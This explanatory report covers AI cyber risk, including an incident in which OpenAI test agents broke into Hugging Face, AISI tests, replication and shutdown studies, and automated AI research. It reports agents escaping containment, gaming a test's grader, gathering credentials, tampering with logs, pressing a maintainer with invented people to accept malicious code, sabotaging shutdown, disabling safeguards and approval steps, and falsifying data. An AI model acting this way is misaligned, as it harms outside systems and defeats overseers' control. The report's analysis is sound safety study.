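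The fear is that many systems might fail together. Suppose 100 water companies each have a 5% chance of a serious cyberattack this year. If they all use different software and the attacks are unrelated, about five companies will suffer one, and the chance that 20 or more do is below one in a million. If they all rely on the same component, and the 5% is the chance that an attacker finds a flaw in it, the average is still five, but there is a one-in-twenty chance that all 100 fail at once. No neighbouring company could then lend engineers or spare parts, and the failure could spread to the hospitals and power stations that need the water.

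A single fault in widely shared software can disrupt many organisations at once. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled about 8.5 million Windows computers and disrupted airlines, hospitals and banks. The fault was accidental, and most affected organisations recovered within days.

AI could increase the danger by finding flaws in widely used components and by making it easier to attack many different systems separately. Power plants and waterworks have always had weaknesses, but hackers needed a long time to understand each one's machinery. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reports that AI has drastically reduced that effort, and that someone has already attacked US water systems with a script that AI apparently wrote.

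In June 2026, intelligence agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned of AI-enabled attacks on advanced systems. "The timeline is not years, it is months," they said, according to NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn*. More than 100 companies gave a similar timescale in an open letter in August. Some of the signatories sell security products or AI models, so they have both inside knowledge and a commercial interest in raising the alarm.

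An attack that costs tens of billions of dollars is plausible, since NotPetya came close to that without AI. Thousands of deaths would probably require long failures of power, water or hospital care in several places at once. A state at war is most likely to attempt this, because criminals want their victims able to pay and most states fear retaliation. AI matters most when a motivated attacker lacks the staff to carry out an attack.

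### Does AI favour attack or defence?

Defenders have some advantages. They can read their own source code and search it for flaws before they release a product, and a single fix protects every customer who installs it. Their AI tools are at least as good as the attackers'. The August letter also stresses defenders' advantages, describing AI as "already giving defenders new ways to fix weaknesses" (quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

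But an attacker needs only one unfixed flaw. By 22 May, Anthropic and its helpers had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers of open-source software, who had fixed 75, or 14%. Many reports were recent, and Anthropic probably missed some fixes in its count. But several maintainers, who are often volunteers, asked Anthropic to slow down because they couldn't keep up. Companies that used an ordinary commercial Claude model on their own code fixed over 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

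Suppose a volunteer team can fix ten flaws a month, and people using AI report 50 a month to it. After six months, 240 flaws are waiting to be fixed. If attackers have also found three in ten of them, they can exploit 72. Finding flaws faster makes the software safer only if repairs also speed up, or if the attackers' tools would have missed most of the flaws the defenders' tools found. A published fix can also show attackers where the flaw was, which endangers everyone who has not installed the fix.

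Long-run security depends heavily on how many serious flaws software contains. If there are few, each repair makes a program safer and AI could one day help find and fix nearly all of them, but if there are many, an attacker can look for another after each repair. The Firefox figures don't settle which is the case, because the rise from a couple of dozen to 271 shows how much the search improved, not how many flaws remain.

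Anthropic expects defenders to win eventually, after a dangerous period in which people find flaws quickly and repair them slowly. That seems right for large software companies, but it is less convincing for a small waterworks whose machines cannot take updates. The dangerous period there may last until someone replaces the machines.

### The dispute over AI and encryption

Banks, browsers and messaging apps rely on a handful of encryption methods. A serious weakness in the mathematics behind one of them would affect systems worldwide, and an ordinary software update could not fix it.

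In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* reported that researchers using Mythos Preview had found a better attack on HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures, and another on a deliberately weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither attack affected any system in use. The cryptographer Matthew Green, whom Willison (2026) quotes, thought the timing could hardly be better, because the world is just moving to "post-quantum" encryption, new methods meant to withstand future quantum computers, and it is better to discover a bad method before everyone adopts it.

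On 2 December the US National Security Agency (NSA) urged operators of national security systems to move faster to quantum-resistant encryption and to make it easy to switch between methods (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*). Adversaries are already collecting encrypted messages and could read them later if they learned to break the encryption. The agency also warned that some equipment on sale today may be impossible to secure later (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems*). Experts said they saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption (Geller, 2026, *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*).

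A day later, The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and keep any further work within a small team that coordinates with the agency (Faisal, 2026). On 5 December the two companies said in a joint statement that they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat and did not affect the American post-quantum standards. The companies had told the government, restricted access to the findings and decided not to publish their methods, but they did not announce a pause.

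VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, adds that Google had also reported progress, though less. The companies had not broken the encryption, but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. VandeHei reports that the administration did ask for a pause, partly because intelligence officials feared that China might steal the work. It is unclear whether every company complied. Barrett (2026), in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*, reported on 8 December that the NSA disputes having asked for a pause, and outsiders cannot tell which version is right.

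The case for pausing research is that an attacker could use a stolen discovery at once, while moving to new encryption takes years. Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, accepts the need for secrecy about specific weaknesses but opposes slowing research. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) argues that nobody can confine mathematical discoveries to one country or a few laboratories, and that people come to trust encryption when attempts to break it fail. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but most of the argument does not depend on that interest.

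A pause gains time only if rivals don't make the same discovery, and two companies have just made similar ones independently. That favours Goldwasser's position, combined with tight security around the results. How soon everyone changes their encryption matters more. OpenAI and Anthropic now plan to finish changing theirs in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than previously planned. Most organisations have fewer specialists and may take longer. New encryption also won't protect messages that an adversary has already copied.

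VandeHei also reports that the administration has rejected or held back several unreleased AI models after NSA scrutiny, and likens this to a secret regulatory regime. The NSA has the expertise for such reviews, but developers and the public can hardly challenge a decision without knowing the reasons for it.

### Faster repairs and stronger operators

By long-standing convention, someone who finds a software flaw gives the developer 90 days to fix it before publishing. AI tools may let attackers find the same flaw much sooner. Anthropic therefore wants governments to review these deadlines and to fund their cybersecurity agencies to handle 10 to 100 times as many reports, each within seven days. It also wants operators of critical infrastructure to install updates on a binding schedule suited to their sector. A faulty update can shut down the systems it is meant to protect, as CrowdStrike's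 did in 2024, so there is good reason to fit the schedule to each sector and for governments to fund better testing tools, as Anthropic also proposes.

Some equipment is too old to update. Anthropic proposes that manufacturers publish when support for a product will end, and that public money be used to help operators find such machines, isolate them from networks and replace the most dangerous first. This is slow and expensive, but it is the only measure here that permanently removes the weakest targets.

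The operators in most danger are often the least able to defend themselves, such as rural electricity cooperatives, small water utilities and regional hospitals. Anthropic suggests sending them engineers and setting up regional centres to monitor many networks. The work would start with basics, such as listing every machine, installing overdue updates and keeping industrial equipment off the internet. Anthropic also recommends a national reserve of control equipment for power grids and waterworks. Replacements can take a long time to arrive, so a reserve could shorten an outage from months to days.

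These proposals need public money, but funding so far lags behind agreement on them. The August letter asked governments and companies for many of the same things, but its signatories made no commitments and set no deadlines.

### Tiered access for defenders

Developers now try to give defenders abilities that they withhold from everyone else. In October, Anthropic opened an expanded programme in which security professionals can apply for one of three levels of access and have fewer requests blocked than ordinary users do. OpenAI had a small group test Astra and planned to give defenders wider access later through a programme called Daybreak Blue.

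The main objection to restricting access is that it slows defenders as well as attackers, because finding a flaw to repair it looks much like finding one to exploit it. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* reports that OpenAI accepts this. The company's limits will prevent some legitimate work by agencies and businesses, and its monitors may interrupt tasks unrelated to security. Criminals can sometimes avoid the access checks, as the activist did by running a month-long campaign on stolen access keys.

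The objection is weaker for the most powerful models, because defenders can find many flaws with ordinary ones and struggle to fix even those. It is stronger for small operators, which may lack the staff to apply for access or use it. These operators would gain more if their software vendors had the strongest models and sent them the fixes. That would be too slow in a major attack, and the August letter asks AI companies to give defenders their most capable models for the duration, along with money and training.

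## AI systems acting on their own in computer networks

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company whose website lets developers share AI models and datasets. Nobody had asked them to. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and exploit software flaws, and OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure their full ability. It had tried to keep them off the internet and apart from one another, but they got online and, between 11 and 13 July, compromised part of the infrastructure behind Hugging Face's website. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of this to a research model that the company never meant to release, and a smaller part to GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model.

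Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first, through its AI-based monitoring. Its staff closed the way in, rebuilt the affected machines and reported the matter to law enforcement. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July, describes an attack by an autonomous AI system but does not identify whose system it was. OpenAI's own alarm came on 19 July, eleven days after this group of agents first got online. The next day OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some login credentials that OpenAI's investigation had found. According to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, Hugging Face had already cancelled them, and OpenAI realised only then that its agents were the attackers.

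The damage was limited. Hugging Face later found that the agents had read five customer datasets, all apparently connected with the test, and some technical records of searches (summary quoted in Schneier, 2026, *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*). OpenAI's technical report adds that they downloaded four private collections of Hugging Face's code. Hugging Face found no tampering with the models and datasets it hosts for the public. The agents also got into accounts on four other services, as Fortune (2026) reports, and by 19 July they had administrator control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI reports no effect on its customers, but its largest planned training run was still on hold in late August.

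OpenAI had missed several warnings. In late May, an internal team saw an agent exchanging messages with others and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to similar activity in an ExploitGym run, and the on-call team advised that there was no need to stop it. A week later, the agents overloaded an internal service until it failed. OpenAI tightened access and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July, but by the next day agents were online again. The managers who led the response had not understood that the agents were communicating, although others at the company had seen it.

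### What remains in dispute

Hugging Face believes the agents wanted to steal the answers to the test. Three investigators sent to OpenAI by METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the risks of misaligned AI, reached a slightly different view. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents used an improvised message board and about 700 of them joined the attack. Those 700 mainly wanted to learn how the test's scoring program worked so they could fool it, because they believed it would reject answers obtained by cheating. OpenAI's version had no such check, so attacking another company did not improve their scores.

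It is also unclear who should be held responsible for the break-in. Schneier, a security expert, asks why nobody has charged OpenAI under the main US computer crime law. He compares the case with the Morris worm, a program that disabled thousands of computers after a student released it as an experiment in 1988. The comparison is imperfect, because the student released his program deliberately, while OpenAI was trying to contain its agents. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* quotes Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, as saying he strongly believes OpenAI had no malicious intent. A law built around intent deals poorly with companies that are careless but mean no harm.

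The victim found the intrusion itself and went to the police before it knew who was responsible. This is hard to reconcile with a publicity stunt to show off powerful models, which some commentators suspected, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. Developers do, however, benefit when their products look powerful.

### Why misuse and loss of control meet in computing

An AI system can act in a computer network without human help, and the hacking skills that help a criminal would also help an AI system acting without permission. A criminal can use a hacked server to store stolen files, and an AI system can use one for computing power. Stolen credentials might give access to a bank's records or to a developer's model weights, which a person or an AI system could then copy and run elsewhere. The techniques that hide an intruder from a company's security team could also hide an AI agent from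 the people trying to shut it down.

OpenAI therefore designed its safeguards for Astra to cover both malicious users and unauthorised actions by the model. Some defences work against both. Hugging Face, for example, stopped the July intrusion without knowing whether a criminal had ordered it. But a filter that refuses harmful requests does little to stop a model from taking harmful actions that nobody requested.

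### What a catastrophe would require

An AI system acting on its own could cause a catastrophe only if it had a motive or a faulty goal, the ability and opportunity to act on it, enough persistence to survive attempts to stop it, and a way to do harm on a very large scale. The evidence is much stronger for some of these conditions than for others.

A model can have a faulty goal without malice, and this condition has clearly been met in its mild form. Training rewards a model for success, and models sometimes learn to get the reward without doing the task properly, which researchers call reward hacking. Before the July incident, 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and some of the tasks were impossible. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models,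 reported in July that it had found cheating in all its evaluations of cyber ability.

There is much less evidence of an AI system seeking power or freedom. The most worrying sign in OpenAI's account is that some agents stopped working on their own tasks and began gathering credentials and access that might help the group. Theorists have long predicted such behaviour, because more resources make almost any goal easier to reach. Still, the group's projects were mostly aimed at passing the test.

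The July agents had considerable ability, and Astra has more. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the security company Irregular gave Astra 226 realistic hacking challenges. Astra solved 86, and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. But neither model solved any of the seven hardest challenges, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI's own testers had more success against hardened software, so the apparent limit of Astra's ability depends partly on who tests it and how.

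People control opportunity more directly than the other conditions, but they have been careless with it. In another test, Irregular accidentally left models connected to the internet. The fictional target happened to have the same name as a real website, and an OpenAI model attacked the real one, according to an OpenAI post quoted by Willison (2026). After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI found that the instructions and software surrounding its commercial models could make attacks on infrastructure more than 100 times rarer in its tests. OpenAI also estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. That estimate is probably somewhat optimistic, because OpenAI used what it learned from the incident to improve the monitoring.

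The agents were persistent in that they rebuilt their message board after OpenAI wiped it. But they ran on OpenAI's computers, so the company could end their runs once it understood what was happening. The harm so far, involving five datasets and some private code, is nowhere near the scale of thousands of deaths.

A long list of conditions for catastrophe can be falsely reassuring, because faster AI progress could make several of them more likely at once. In an invented example with five conditions, each has a one-in-five chance of being met if the earlier ones are. The chance that all five are met is 0.2⁵, or about 1 in 3,100. If a more capable model raises the chance to three in five for ability, persistence and large harm, the overall chance becomes 0.6³ × 0.2², or about 1 in 116, which is 27 times as high.

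### Could a model copy itself?

A system that can install copies of itself on other computers would be much harder to stop. AISI's RepliBench, published in 2025, divides this ability into getting money and computing power, obtaining the model's weights, installing a copy, and keeping it running. Its 86 tasks fall into 20 groups. The best of the five models tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than 50% chance of succeeding within ten attempts in 15 of the groups. It struggled to pass cloud companies' identity checks and to set up copies that would last.

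Models have since improved in some of the abilities they would need to evade human control, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. By the end of 2025, two models had success rates above 60% on the institute's replication tests. In an earlier experiment at Fudan University in Shanghai, which drew more dramatic headlines, two open-weight models copied themselves in 50% and 90% of trials. However, the researchers had told them to do so and had put the weights on the same machine, so the models did not need to steal anything.

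These tests measure ability, not whether a model would try without being told. They also break the problem into separate tasks, usually with weak security, while a real system would have to complete every step and find enough specialised chips to run on. But the models tested are much weaker than those of July 2026, so the results are best read as a minimum for what current models can do. OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face incident does not mention any copying of weights.

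In 2025, Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, tested whether OpenAI's o3 model would allow itself to be shut down. It gave the model a series of maths problems and warned it that the computer would shut down partway through. The model sabotaged the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs. That fell to seven of 100 when the instructions explicitly told it to allow the shutdown. The usual explanation is that shutting down would have kept o3 from finishing the problems, but seven failures in 100 is still a lot for an instruction that should always be followed.

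### The British tests

AISI had its own incident in the last week of July. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a cyber exercise with seven models. In ten of these runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the real internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI ended the runs within an hour of the first alert and has found no resulting harm.

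The institute had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and it had turned off the developers' cyber filters. OpenAI points out that the instructions listed the networks the agents were allowed to attack and several systems they were not. The instructions did not cover what the agents should avoid on the internet. In some runs, an error in the instructions made the task look impossible by legitimate means, but agents also misbehaved in runs without that error.

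AISI then used a simulation to study this behaviour in Astra. Other AI models simulated the internet, so Astra could not affect real people or systems. Astra had to solve hard cyber challenges after earlier attempts had failed, and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. When the rules did not mention the internet, Astra took unauthorised actions in 60 of 499 runs, or 12%. These included supply-chain attacks, which plant malicious code in software that other programs rely on. When the rules more explicitly excluded the internet, it took unauthorised actions in two of 500 runs, or 0.4%.

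A clear rule prevented nearly all the attacks, with almost no downside. But developers run these tests with many agents. OpenAI's July evaluation started tens of thousands, and at a rate of 0.4%, about 40 in every 10,000 would still break the rule. Someone also has to think of the rule beforehand. Astra often reasoned about the limits of its task and then crossed them. It usually tried to get the user's permission, but sometimes went ahead when the only reply was an automated message.

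### Does behaviour in tests predict behaviour in use?

Astra often considered whether its surroundings were simulated, and sometimes spotted mistakes in the simulation. AISI's result is much less alarming if Astra attacks only when it correctly concludes that nothing is real. That isn't safe to assume, because in earlier incidents models from other developers called real parts of their environment fake and then acted on that conclusion.

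The same problem affects reassuring results. Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, found that Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of one experiment, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. Yet in about half of all samples at the highest reasoning setting, Astra mentioned that it might be in a test. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way.

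Results also depend on which kind of forbidden action a test makes possible. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that in one OpenAI test, Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and Astra never did. But AISI found in its own simulation that Astra attempted unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than OpenAI's earlier models. A model may learn to leave one kind of forbidden target alone and still attack another, so a perfect score shows only that the developer has dealt with the behaviour the test covers.

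OpenAI tested conditions closer to ordinary use by replaying 54,218 past tasks from its own staff, with AI imitating the surrounding software. Its monitor flagged serious misbehaviour by Astra in 34 tasks, or about one in 1,600, and by Sol in 73. In one case, a user asked Astra to deploy an urgent change, and Astra altered the safeguard that blocked it. This was a small, mundane version of what happened in July, though nobody had set Astra a hacking challenge. AISI sees no clear sign, outside tests, of behaviour like that in its own incident. The extreme cases may well occur only in unusual conditions, but models also work around obstacles in more ordinary ones.

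Test results can still change what a developer does. In September 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests.

### Excessive zeal or early loss of control?

The simplest reading of the July incidents is that the agents tried too hard to complete their tasks. They had difficult or impossible assignments, little reason to stop, and fewer safeguards than usual. Some agents refused to join in. One that read about the break-in on the message board called it "clearly unethical" in its reasoning. Others objected to deceiving people, and a few interfered with the transfer of private data. Some agents tampered with the records of their own activity, but Greenblatt (2026) reports in a summary of the full investigation that they rarely seemed to be trying to deceive humans.

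Zeal alone explains other parts of the record less well. Agents with different tasks divided the work among themselves and adopted one another's goals. One agent hesitated because attacking Hugging Face was outside its instructions, then continued when another agent told it to go ahead, which it treated as authorisation. OpenAI had not lost control in the full sense, since it could still shut the system down, but for eleven days that ability was of little use because OpenAI did not know it needed to intervene.

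The two readings lead to different remedies. An overzealous system should respond to clearer rules, as Astra's much better results under an explicit rule suggest, and to training that rewards it for giving up on a broken task. A system with a settled aim of its own might follow the rules only while it expected someone to be watching. The evidence so far favours excessive zeal, but a much more capable system could still do enormous damage in pursuit of a trivial goal.

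Developers have become somewhat more worried. OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot". In August 2026, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk posed by misalignment in its models from "very low" to "low". These labels are not probabilities, so they show that Anthropic's assessment of the risk rose but give only a rough idea of how large the risk is.

### Reporting and independent investigation

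On 23 July, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which cites the Hugging Face break-in. The bill would require large developers to be able to slow, suspend or shut down their most powerful models if the Secretary of Homeland Security ordered it. They would also have to report certain events, including ten or more deaths, $100 million in damage, or a loss of control. But the reporting duty covers only events outside "structured testing", according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

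The bill might not have required OpenAI to report the July break-in, because it happened during a structured test. Exempting such tests makes sense while they stay inside the laboratory, where developers should be free to provoke bad behaviour, but not once an agent has reached someone else's computers. A better rule would require a report whenever an AI system gains unauthorised access to an outside system, whatever its developer was doing at the time.

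METR wants independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents, according to The Decoder. It carried out a limited investigation with Redwood at OpenAI, where the investigators received about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning over six days. They took no payment except free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000, which they needed because the records were far too long for people to read. They could not question the main model involved, and their agreement did not cover OpenAI's safeguards, the full extent of the breach or the company's plans for preventing another.

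OpenAI could also remove any non-public information beyond the basic terms of the work. Wijk and colleagues admit that the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting investigators affected some of their drafting decisions, though they stand by their conclusions. Plane crash investigators do not need an invitation from the airline. A public body with a legal right to the evidence would avoid the problem, if it could protect trade secrets and hire people with the right skills.

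### Limits on what agents can reach

AISI now requires a specific reason before giving agents internet access in a test, and is adding monitoring that can block actions as they happen. It also checks that tasks have a legitimate solution. OpenAI has separated its test environments more strictly and requires monitoring of its stronger models' reasoning whenever they use tools in training or tests. It is also training models to stop safely when a task is impossible and to distrust instructions from other agents.

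These limits have drawbacks. A test without internet access may underestimate what an attacker could do, and an office assistant that must ask before every step is not much help. A reasonable compromise is to give each agent only the access its task needs, prevent it from widening that access itself, and require a person's approval for steps that are hard to undo. In one of OpenAI's replayed tasks, Astra set up a helper to run every hour, gave it every available permission and turned off the approval step, although the user had asked for something much narrower.

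### Stopping a system outside its developer's control

OpenAI now expects its staff to pause any activity that sets off its most severe alerts unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. It has also promised clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve a restart, and eventually wants the most serious cases to trigger an automatic shutdown. These changes address the mistake of 27 June, when staff saw the activity and let it continue.

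Such a plan, like the shutdown power in the AI Kill Switch Act, works only while the model runs on computers that the developer controls. If a copy were running elsewhere, the response would be more like that to a major cyberattack. Investigators would have to find the machines, persuade their owners to disconnect them, and cancel any stolen credentials, possibly in several countries at once. Companies and governments would need to agree beforehand on whom to call and who has the authority to cut off a customer.

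Defenders would also need AI tools that work in an emergency. Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but the models' safety filters blocked the requests because the evidence contained real attack commands. The company switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own computers and finished in hours what would normally take days. It advises others to choose and test such a model before they need it. The emergency access for defenders requested in the August open letter would also help. Cloud companies could help by checking who rents their computers. The models in the 2025 replication tests had particular trouble with such checks, though newer models may find them easier.

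## Automated AI research

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic announced in an amended filing for its stock market listing that it had met the threshold for AI-accelerated progress in its safety policy. It based the judgement on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". Days earlier, it had told investors only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, according to Cotra (2026) in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*.

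To cross the threshold in the version of the policy in force since July, Anthropic must observe or expect its models to be improving twice as fast as in the fastest sustained period before AI contributed much to the research. The speed-up must also plausibly come from AI doing AI research rather than from more computing power or other inputs. Counting expectations makes sense because safeguards begun only after a speed-up may come too late. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in its study of Anthropic, thinks the company had already crossed the threshold on observed progress alone.

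### A danger without a weapon

Automated AI research is on the lists because it could bring every other danger sooner and leave less time to prepare, though it does no direct harm itself. For example, if AI had been advancing twice as fast, the head start that Project Glasswing gave defenders would have been about half as long, but the volunteers who repair open-source software would still have needed as much time to fix it.

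Faster research could also produce better safeguards, since the same models can test other models and repair software. But building stockpiles, installing new machinery at waterworks and passing new laws take time for reasons that have little to do with AI. Inside a company, the benefit depends largely on how it divides its computing power between safety and making models more capable. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had planned to check that division at Anthropic, but the company ended the check before METR had reached any conclusion.

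Another risk is that one company or state pulls far ahead. If a developer with a six-month lead over a rival doubles its pace while the rival does not, a year later its lead is worth 18 months of progress at the old pace. A developer that kept its best models for its own use could do this without outsiders noticing, and would then have abilities in hacking or weapons research that nobody else could match or check. So far, several developers have stayed close together, and a speed-up they all shared would not widen the gaps.

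Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in a September essay that AI's growing ability to build its successors could "outrun our ability to understand and control these systems". If AI does most of the work on the next model, people have fewer chances to notice mistakes or sabotage.

### The feedback loop and its bottlenecks

The loop begins when a developer's own researchers use its new model to write code, set up experiments and analyse results, which lets them test more ideas. Some of those ideas lead to training methods that produce a more capable model with the same computing power. The developer uses these methods to train its next model, which helps the researchers more than the last one did.

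The current stage is partial acceleration, in which AI speeds up some of the research while people do the rest and decide what to try. Under full automation, AI could advance AI research without human help, at least about as fast as human researchers would. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* uses a similar definition. An intelligence explosion would go further, with each improvement speeding up the next so much that AI went from roughly human ability to far beyond it within months or a few years.

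Even if AI speeds up some parts of research, the parts that stay slow limit how much faster the whole can go. Suppose that, of the ten weeks a project takes, researchers spend five writing code, three waiting for experiments to run on the company's chips, and two deciding what to try and interpreting the results. If AI makes the coding ten times as fast, the project still takes five and a half weeks.

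0.5 + 3 + 2 = 5.5 weeks

With the coding ten times as fast, the whole project is only about 1.8 times as fast. Even if the coding took no time, the project would take five weeks. If AI made both the coding and the thinking ten times as fast, the project would take 3.7 weeks, a speed-up of 2.7, and the researchers would spend most of that time waiting for experiments. To go beyond a speed-up of 3.3, the company would have to buy more chips or find experiments that need fewer.

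Real research teams adapt, so the limits are less strict than in this invented example. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that one Anthropic researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more ideas. But ten quick experiments can still produce no useful results.

Whether the loop speeds itself up also depends on how much harder each improvement is to find than the last. Suppose the first new generation of models takes 12 months and each generation doubles the speed of research. If every generation needs the same amount of work, the next ones take six months, three months and six weeks. If each needs twice as much work as the one before, they keep arriving every 12 months. If each needs three times as much, the intervals grow to 18 months and then 27.

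### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The best outside evidence on how much AI has sped up AI research is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use. They did not ask to try the unreleased models themselves.

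*Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026), an Associated Press article, reports that most of a team assessing Anthropic's progress concluded that the company was probably improving its models' benchmark performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. A figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them.

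The published part of the case relies on Anthropic's version of an index, designed by the research group Epoch AI, that combines many benchmarks into one score. METR estimated that this score had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Different assumptions about how hard the tasks are gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

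When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier progress may have been understated, making the recent rise look too large. Or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models, which would make the comparison misleading.

The scores of unreleased internal models make it much harder to argue that there was one jump, with Mythos, and no lasting change of pace. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looks only at public models can still argue this.

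Doubling the pace of well-specified tasks does not double the pace of everything. A program or another model can grade such tasks, but there is no answer key for choosing a promising line of research. Anthropic's models are also approaching the maximum score on many of the benchmarks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure.

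METR is trying more direct methods. Its *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants were randomly given either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Everyone had eight hours of active working time to make the same training script run faster. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that the others reached in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. That is a large difference between two models from the same year, but the pilot tested only one task, and its goal was easy to measure, which is where AI helps most.

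### How much of the speed-up comes from AI?

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but says this is very uncertain. It is confident that faster growth in training compute (the computing power used to train the models) was not the cause. Other factors probably mattered a lot in late 2025, when the acceleration began, and one researcher said hiring was probably the largest. Anthropic's staff disagree among themselves about AI's share.

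The cause of an acceleration in AI progress is hard to establish. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates an earlier 90% increase in the pace of progress to April 2024, roughly when developers turned to reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer. AI contributed far less to research then, so a new training method can apparently produce a speed-up of this size without much help from AI.

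Cotra uses METR's figure to estimate how much AI must be speeding up each researcher. Better models come from more training compute and better methods. If compute keeps growing at the same rate, methods must improve two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Improving methods takes researchers' work and experiments. In a simple model that gives the two equal weight, researchers must work four to nine times as fast to achieve this. Because researchers find the easy ideas first, Cotra thinks the figure today may be about ten.

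In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that the best internal model sped up their own work by about 12 times on average. The agreement with Cotra's figure is weaker evidence than it appears, because METR treats the polls, in which people voted with emoji, as very loose evidence, and Cotra's estimate depends on a chain of assumptions.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes the 80%. Training compute is not the same as the computing power a company uses for experiments, and a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to buy them more of it. Tadepalli uses a model from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research:

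software progress ∝ (labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

Suppose methods are improving 2.5 times as fast as before. If research compute has stayed the same, labour must be about 5.3 times as productive. If the company has tripled its research compute, labour only needs to be about 2.2 times as productive, and the extra compute explains slightly more than half of the speed-up. The tripling is hypothetical, but Tadepalli also concludes that AI accounts for less than half of the speed-up.

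This dispute is partly about words, since AI may be the reason the company bought the extra chips. But the difference matters in practice, because if the loop needs ever more research compute to keep going, a chip shortage or a law limiting chips would slow it down.

### What the public could not see

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's assessment. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including estimates of how fast training methods were improving and details of bottlenecks. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers".

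This reason has some merit, because a detailed account of how Anthropic speeds up its research could help other companies do the same, which is what people are worried about. Redacting those details also protects Anthropic's commercial lead, and outsiders cannot tell how much each motive counted. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder in charge of the company's scaling policy, admitted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

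METR took no payment, apart from free use of Anthropic's models. It disclosed that one team member had received a job offer from Anthropic during talks with the company and declined it, and that a colleague without that conflict had reviewed this person's work. It also acknowledged that it could lose access in future if it criticised redactions.

### The August and February reports

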